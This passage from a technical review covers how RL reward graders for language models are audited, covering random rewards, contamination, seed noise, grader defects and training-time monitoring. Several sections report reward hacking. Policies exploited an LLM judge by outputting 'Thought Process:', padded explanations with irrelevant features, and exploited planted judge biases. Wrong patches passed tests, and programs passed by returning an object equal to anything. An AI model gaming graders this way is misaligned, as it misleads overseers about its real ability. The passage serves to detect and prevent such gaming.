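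It doesn't yet explain why random rewards would bring out the memorised answers. Clipping offers a possible mechanism. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and let $\varepsilon$ be the clipping limit, often 0.2. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average while $\rho$ stays between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Above that range, clipping removes the upward pushes, so the average push is down. Below it, clipping removes the downward pushes, so the average push is up:

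$$G(\rho) = \begin{cases} +\mu & \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu & \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is positive. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never gets the downward push, but it gets the upward one if it falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross either limit, 0.4 or 0.6, and usually stays between them. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

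Shao and colleagues argued that clipping strengthens Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics. Wu and colleagues think that clipping mostly strengthens memorised answers, which already have high probabilities. Clipping and contamination can therefore be part of the same explanation. A third group, whom Gupta and Joshi also cite, calculated that the clipping effect is too small to matter and found gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also questions whether clipping provides a useful learning signal.

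Part of the gain comes from the policy simply getting used to the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. Wu and colleagues found that the two untrained Qwen base models scored about 20 to 28 points lower on MATH-500 when the prompt used this template. The usual starting score is therefore too low, and much of the apparent improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the accuracy it already had without the template.

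To remove memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 or 10 steps. The exact answers were often long decimals that the model rarely matched, so they gave partial credit:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\right)$$

where $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ is the right one. If the right answer is 10 and the model gives 10.5, the score is $1 - 0.25 - 0.025 = 0.725$. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, and the trained model's average score exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained one. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, which faded on the 10-step ones. When the researchers reversed the rewards, performance collapsed.

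Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The new problems differ from MATH-500 in subject and scoring as well as in familiarity. The clipping mechanism also depends on the model's confidence, which can be high even on a problem it has never seen. A more direct test would compare old and new competition problems of equal difficulty. The gains disappeared on AIME 2025, which comes closer to such a test, but that exam has only 30 questions and is harder for Qwen than the 2024 one.

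Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B also improved when trained on incorrect rewards, while a Llama and an OLMo model did not. But Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of memorisation than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems.

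Random rewards are also useful as a control. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) observes that few papers compare a new reward with random rewards as a floor and the answer key as a ceiling. Suppose a new grader raises accuracy on MATH-500 by 25 points. This is 86 percent of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. But random rewards alone raise accuracy by 21.4 points, so the new grader adds 3.6 of a possible 7.7 points, or 47 percent.

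### Chance and settings

Small benchmarks give noisy scores. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices a model makes as it writes. A model's score on AIME 2024 could vary by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random those choices are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8 points.

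They then tested many published models under the same conditions, with ten runs on each AIME exam and three on MATH-500. The table shows how many percentage points some models trained with reinforcement learning scored above their starting models.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
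| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |

The original report on the Open-RS models listed gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the only model trained from R1-Distill-1.5B that improved significantly across benchmarks.

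Repeating a test makes it easier to tell a real gain from chance. FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2024 was 7.6 points, and the two models' scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 4.3 and 4.8 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, so a gain of 7.6 points from one pair of runs would be weak evidence of improvement. Averaging ten runs for each model reduces the standard deviation to about 2.0 points. The gain is then unlikely to be sampling luck, but more runs can't show how the models would do on 30 different questions.

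LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. Both models were trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 questions from memory and none of the 2025 ones, so contamination may partly explain the gap. The base model also scored only 8.7 percent on the 2025 exam, which is harder, so a modest improvement in ability might not show there.

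These repeated tests all use finished models, but training also involves chance. Two runs of the same recipe produce different policies, and repeatedly testing only one of them can't show how much they differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on supervised examples three times, with different seeds. The scores varied more between these runs than with any change the researchers made to the data or the method.

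The variation is sometimes smaller. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning on programming problems and found standard deviations over three seeds of at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. A gain of 3 points would be convincing there but could easily be noise on AIME. Papers therefore need to report the variation for their own task, including the variation between training runs.

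### When a grader has no room left

Even with enough runs, different scorers could disagree about how much a model has improved. Fetanat (2026) tested this in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* by training separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics or code, using five different graders as the reward. Fetanat then ran several scorers on each copy's saved answers and calculated pass@32 for each scorer.

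For mathematics, the five scorers were an exact-match checker, one that allows small numerical differences, one that tests algebraic equality, and two language model judges with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The untrained model scored between 61.5 and 64.7 percent, depending on the scorer. After training, scores rose by 28 to 33 points, and the five scores for any one trained model were within 1.1 points of each other.

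Changing the training seed affected the gains at least as much as changing the reward. Three runs with the exact-match reward and different seeds gained 33.0, 29.3 and 29.0 points on the exact-match scorer. With a single seed, the five rewards produced gains between 29.1 and 33.0 points on that scorer. The differences between rewards could therefore be due to chance, so the experiment can't show which reward trains the best model.

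The agreement among the five scorers makes it unlikely that one checker's quirks created the gain, but other explanations remain. All five judge answers by much the same criterion, so they could all miss the same flaws in reasoning. The test also included MATH-500, which Qwen2.5 models had partly memorised. The starting score is also surprisingly low, given that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1 percent for the same model on MATH-500 with a single attempt, and the rest of Fetanat's test consists of easier grade-school problems. Something in the setup, such as the prompt or a length limit, may have lowered the untrained model's score, in which case part of the gain could come from adapting to that setup.

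On code, the two judges had little room to measure a gain. They accepted at least one answer from the untrained model on 96.0 and 95.5 percent of the 421 problems. After training, they reported these gains in percentage points:

| Training reward | Gain according to the 72B judge | Gain according to the 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 72B judge, first seed | +0.71 | +0.48 |
| 72B judge, second seed | +0.71 | +1.43 |
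| 7B judge | +0.24 | +0.71 |

One problem is worth 0.24 points, so the gains correspond to between one and six problems. The two judges also rank the trained models differently. Fetanat concludes that the effect of training on code is unresolved. (He withheld the test-based scores of the trained models because his code grader had defects.)

Counting only one attempt per problem leaves more room for improvement, since the judges then gave the untrained model 84.0 and 81.4 percent. The measured gains were still only 0.8 to 1.5 points, so the ceiling isn't the only reason they were small. Training may have helped little, or the judges may be poor at telling whether code works.

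There is some evidence for the second possibility. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that state the required function name, the larger judge gave two untrained models scores 5 to 9 points higher than running the tests did. On MBPP the difference was over 80 points, mostly because Fetanat's prompts didn't state the function name that the tests expected, so the tests failed many programs just for using another name. Adding the name raised Qwen's test-based pass@128 from 12.5 to 79.4 percent.

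### Passing the tests and passing review

Code that passes its tests may still not be code a developer would use. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with code's usability. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work.

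Only four of those 15 solutions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or typing problems. METR estimated that fixing each one would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers averaged on the tasks. The agent had done much of the work. However, four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

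METR (2026) addressed these problems in a larger study. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in Python projects. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written the code. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent.

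After this adjustment, the average acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the average test score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 58 percent and an adjusted acceptance rate of about 33 percent. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the project or didn't solve the problem.

The acceptance rate also rose from older to newer models, although by an estimated 9.6 points per year less than the test score. That difference in growth is uncertain, and it was no longer significant when METR included only the leading model at each time. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, which the tests don't measure. The study is therefore much better evidence that test scores overstate how much code is ready to use than evidence that progress was illusory.

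The comparison is also a limited measure of ability. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request often check one particular implementation, so they may reject other valid solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". This error was rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers found wrongly rejected solutions for only one of 27 issues.

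### Gains that held up

A gain is more credible if it is large compared with the variation between runs and still appears with a different grader and on new questions. Two studies from 2026 meet some of these conditions.

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write instructions for everyday tasks. An 8-billion-parameter judge checked each set for critical failures, which are mistakes that would stop someone from reaching the goal. For example, one answer explained how to sell a share of an apartment but left out the required 30-day wait for the co-owners to respond. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 80.5 percent of cases.

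Reinforcement learning against this judge raised the share of instructions without a critical failure by 10.1 to 13.2 points for three models. Chang and colleagues report that the gains remained when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same responses. Gemini is the more independent check, because the small judge was trained on GPT-5's verdicts. Average scores on 12 other benchmarks rose by 0.06 to 1.05 points, so the models hadn't improved by getting worse at other skills.

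The researchers also looked for simpler explanations. In runs without a reward for keeping to the reference length, the instructions became up to 53 percent longer and the apparent gains were larger. The main runs included that reward, and their instructions stayed close to the reference length.

To measure the effect of memorisation, they trained models on the source documents up to ten times before testing them. The models became very good at predicting the documents' text, but scores rose by at most 3.3 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.1 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Memorisation can therefore help on this benchmark, but its effect on the smaller model, which is closer in size to the ones they trained with reinforcement learning, was much smaller than the gains from that training.

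The model that Mehta and colleagues trained with gated partial credit gained 4.7 to 20.0 points on the six external programming benchmarks. Four of these benchmarks came out after the researchers collected the training tasks, so the tasks couldn't have been adapted from them. The model also improved when run in two agent programs it had never used in training. These programs determine which tools a model has and how it receives information, so the improvement wasn't limited to one familiar setup.

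Some individual gains are uncertain because most scores come from a single run. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build complete software systems, the 20-point gain means the model solved five of 20 tasks instead of one. The starting model scored 31.0 percent on DeepSWE according to the public leaderboard but 26.5 percent in the researchers' own run, a difference of 4.5 points without any training. The overall result is stronger, because the improvement was statistically significant ($p = 0.004$) when the researchers combined the three independent sets of tasks that appeared after data collection.

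The training tasks came from Surge AI, the researchers' company, which has a commercial interest in showing that the tasks work. All six benchmarks use automatic checks, so the study doesn't show whether maintainers would accept more of the model's code.

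## How can a grader be tested before and during training?

Developers can test a grader by giving it responses they already know to be right or wrong. Much of this testing needs no training run or special hardware. Testing has to continue during training, because the policy's answers change and a grader that was accurate at first may become less accurate.

### Known right and wrong answers

The first step is to give the grader right answers in different forms. Xin automated this for four mathematics checkers. The audit took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection is then certainly a mistake, and nobody has to label anything. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. Two of them were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9 percent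 of the cases. (The acceptance rates don't cover exactly the same rewrites, because Xin scored each checker only on the formats it was built to handle.)

With the library's default settings, 93.0 percent of the wrong rejections came from whitespace and punctuation. A developer could probably fix most of these by cleaning up the text before comparing it.

A checker can also crash or time out without giving a verdict, so it helps to count these cases separately. In one of Ray's tests, a tool-call validator couldn't read any of the 80 wrong calls it was given, so it accepted none of them and appeared perfect.

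The second step is to test the grader on wrong answers, including near misses of different sizes. The checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 rejected every off-by-one answer when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upward, so a test with only small numbers would have missed this error.

Testing a grader on wrong answers also shows which repairs matter most. Ray started with a tool-call grader that checked only for the required fields, and it accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, and checking the argument values reduced it to 187. Rejecting extra fields, duplicates and surrounding text removed the rest.

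The wrong answers used to test an LLM judge should include empty and meaningless ones. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic opening phrases raised the average false positive rate to 66.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6 percent for GPT-4o. In one training run with a judge that had this weakness, 94 percent of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

These tests require few resources, but they can't find an exploit that nobody thought to include. An automated attacker can help find those. Gupta and Joshi cite one that found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 18.4 percent when limited to one attempt per task. In the same study, a language model wrote new tests to close such gaps, but 61.9 percent of them were defective and rejected the reference solution. Developers should therefore repeat the first step after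 every repair.

### Four defects in a code grader

Fetanat's study is a good example of what happens without known wrong answers. After a first analysis, he audited his own code grader and found four defects:

- For HumanEval, the grader defined the function that contains the tests but never called it.
- For APPS, another set of programming problems, it stored the tests but never ran them.
- Six analysis scripts counted a program as a full pass if it passed more than half of its tests.
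- A program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything.

All four flaws could only create false passes, so every affected score was too high. Testing the grader with correct programs would not have exposed any of them, because correct programs pass anyway. Any incorrect program would have exposed the first two, but exposing the third takes a mostly correct program, and exposing the fourth takes a deliberate attack.

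Fetanat dropped the three models he had trained with this grader. He had also planned to compare each run's training score with a reference score, and for these three runs the recorded difference was exactly zero, presumably because the same faulty code produced both scores. Perfect agreement between two graders can therefore mean that they aren't independent.

His rebuilt grader gives credit only if an explicit success message appears after the tests. It passed every reference solution and failed every wrong program he tried.

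### Error rates on the policy's own answers

The next step is to sample the policy's own rollouts and have people, or a much more reliable grader, check them. This is needed because real policies don't produce Xin's rewrites or Ray's wrong answers in the proportions the tests use.

Sampling accepted and rejected responses separately is efficient. Suppose a grader accepts 400 of 1,000 responses. Reviewers check 100 of the accepted responses and find 10 wrong, then check 100 of the rejected responses and find 5 right. This suggests that the grader accepted about 40 wrong answers and 360 right ones, and rejected about 30 right answers and 570 wrong ones. The false positive rate is 40/610, or 6.6 percent, and the false negative rate is 30/390, or 7.7 percent, so J is about 0.86.

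These are rough estimates. If a check of 100 accepted answers finds 10 errors, the true share of errors among all accepted answers could be between about 5 and 17 percent, which would put the false positive rate between about 4 and 11 percent.

Finding no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a grader accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, the chance that it accepts none of 300 is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. More generally, after $n$ wrong answers and no false accepts, the upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence is

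$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if a grader rejects all 300 wrong answers in a test, the result can't rule out that it accepts about 1 percent of wrong answers. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 wrong answers, all rejected. In a training run with five million graded responses, half of them wrong, a 1 percent rate would mean that the grader rewards 25,000 wrong answers.

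The formula assumes independent answers, so it's best to sample one answer per prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on the same prompt. With that correlation, 300 answers sampled eight to a prompt would be equivalent to about 64 independent answers under the standard correction for clustered samples.

Researchers have not agreed on how much grader error is acceptable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81 percent accuracy made a policy worse than its starting point, while judges with at least 92 percent accuracy improved it. But in another study, a checker that was far more accurate than another checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

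### Noise and ranking

Developers can also use a sample of responses to measure noise. Zhang and colleagues had judges assess each response five times on each criterion and calculated how often pairs of verdicts agreed. They also tried strict, neutral and lenient instructions to see whether the verdict changed.

For numerical scores, this noise matters relative to the spread within a group. If $s_g$ is the standard deviation of a group's scores and $s_r$ is the standard deviation when the judge rescores a single response, the spread from real differences between responses is roughly $\sqrt{s_g^2 - s_r^2}$. With $s_g = 0.06$ and $s_r = 0.05$, that spread is about 0.033, and noise makes up about 70 percent of the variance in the group's scores. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would then mostly magnify noise.

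Rescoring needs only extra calls to the judge, but it can't detect an error that the judge makes every time. Consistency also poorly predicts how well a judge trains a policy. In Zhang and colleagues' study, judges that gave no explanation were the most consistent, but they trained the best policy in only 3 of 16 comparisons, while judges that gave a verdict and then explained it did so in 12.

Because GRPO compares responses with each other, ranking them correctly matters more than giving scores at the right level. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measure ranking with the selection error, which is how often the grader prefers the worse of two responses that differ in true reward. A pair that the grader scores equally counts as half an error. The selection error is 0 for a perfect grader and 0.5 for one that ranks at random.

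They tested the measure on a task where a program can calculate the true reward. In this task, a set of rules allows or blocks a request, and the policy must state the decision and cite the features of the request that determined it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several graders. Its true reward was 0.731 before this training.

| What the grader checks | Selection error | True reward after training |
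|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons, exactly | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Reasons, as extracted by an LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

(Two values are from two runs. The LLM judge's selection error comes from the training tasks, the others from a separate test set.)

The third grader can't detect irrelevant features, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one example it cited eight features when three determined the decision. A grader that used an outdated copy of the rules scored responses more than 0.3 too low by the end of training, but it still ranked most of them correctly, and policies trained with it did about as well as those trained on exact scores.

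Arunkumar and colleagues also found that, for the same selection error, graders that score too high on average do more harm than graders that score too low. The padding problem recurred in further runs with different software and models. All ten of these runs lost true reward, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The test therefore seems better at identifying dangerous graders than at predicting how much harm they will do. For most tasks, no program can supply the true ranking, so people would have to rank the test responses.

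### What to monitor during training

During training, developers should track a held-out grader's score alongside the training score. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so a second source is needed to tell the difference.

If the training score rises while the held-out score stalls or falls, someone should read responses on which the two graders disagree, because simple statistics can miss the cause. In the runs with padded explanations, the number of cited features became abnormal within the first third of training, but response length stayed normal.

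Wang and colleagues, who planted known biases in a judge, built an automated auditor that reads the policy's responses without access to the judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six runs in which the policy exploited a bias. The policies began exploiting the biases after 68 to 478 steps, so a short trial run could easily have missed the problem. Detection is harder in programming tasks. Comparing ten attempts at once raised a detector's F1 score from 0.45 to 0.63, but the score stayed at 0.4 or below for cheating that depends on the meaning of the code.

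Developers also need to remeasure the error rates as the policy changes. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, points out that a grader can agree with people on ordinary attempts but fail on the ones that training produces. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested a judge that had no reference answers on answers from models of different strength. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers the judge rejected fell from 68 to 17 percent as the models got stronger, perhaps because stronger models make more convincing mistakes.

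That study compared different models, not stages of one training run. Gupta and Joshi also cite a run that used the policy's own most common answer as the answer key. The reward's accuracy fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. They consider it unproven that graders with a trusted answer key lose accuracy in a similar way. One way to find out is to log every verdict beside a more reliable result, as *VeriCUA* (2026) did for a judge of agents that operate computer programs. Further training of that judge reduced its false negative rate from 10.0 to 4.6 percent.

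A grader can also appear to get worse when it hasn't changed. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied tasks in which a response must meet two conditions, such as the right format and the right answer. Suppose a grader checks only the format and never makes a mistake. A common test is how often it scores a successful response above a failed one, with ties counting as half. If a share $q$ of the failures have the right format, the result is

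$$(1-q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

On grade-school mathematics, the policy learned the format during training, so $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The perfect format grader's result fell from 0.92 to 0.52, close to chance.

Retraining the grader only on the policy's latest answers could make it worse at recognizing formatting errors, because those answers contain almost none. In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, this kind of retraining made graders worse, and keeping old failures in the data prevented this. It's therefore sensible to store wrong answers from early in training and test the grader on them at every checkpoint, along with a fresh sample. Storage costs almost nothing, but the old answers can't represent mistakes that the policy starts making later.

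### Why more judges may add little

Using several judges seems like an easy way to get a more reliable reference, but language models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between the errors of $k$ judges is $\bar{\phi}$, their votes are worth about

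$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

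A panel can still help a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. On the first dataset, the average judge was right 67.5 percent of the time, and using all nine would add 4.5 points. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But nine judges cost about nine times as much as one, and a different kind of check, such as running the code or asking an expert, is likely to add more than another language model.

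### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because published studies often omit details that readers need to interpret the results.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Name, version and settings; how often it returns a verdict; how finely it scores; any limit on a judge's output; which separate grader produced the final results |
| Grader errors | Both error rates, or J and its uncertainty, measured on the policy's own answers when training starts and again when it finishes; whether the errors are random or systematic; results of adversarial tests; share of invalid responses |
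| Training | A trusted score beside the training score; final and best checkpoints; pass@1 and pass@k; variation between seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparisons with random rewards and format-only rewards; questions newer than the model; a test for memorised questions; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the reward is right, not only how often the substitute answer is right |
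| Data | Checks of the answer key; removal of cheating from any examples the model imitates; published verdicts and code |

Many of these items need only record-keeping. The expensive ones are repeated training runs, additional model families and human checks of the policy's answers. More model families are needed because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

The protocol makes results easier to interpret, but it doesn't set a pass mark, and a study could report every item and still have a bad grader.

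### When the specification is incomplete

All these tests compare the grader with some definition of a right answer. If that definition leaves out something important, the grader can pass every test and still reward the wrong behaviour.

Fetanat's rebuilt code grader had a problem of this kind, because his MBPP prompts left out the function names that the tests expected. The missing name caused the error in about 94 percent of Qwen's failed programs. The reference solutions used the right names, so they passed, and the deliberately wrong programs failed as they should. He found the fault only when he looked at why the tests rejected the models' programs.

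Omissions that make a grader too generous are harder to notice, because high scores don't prompt anyone to check. Medical rubrics that rewarded more content but rarely penalized false claims had this fault, and a more accurate judge didn't fix it. Developers can look for such omissions by asking experts who haven't seen the rubric to compare responses from before and after training and explain their preferences. Expert time is expensive, and the experts can miss the same things as the rubric's writers.
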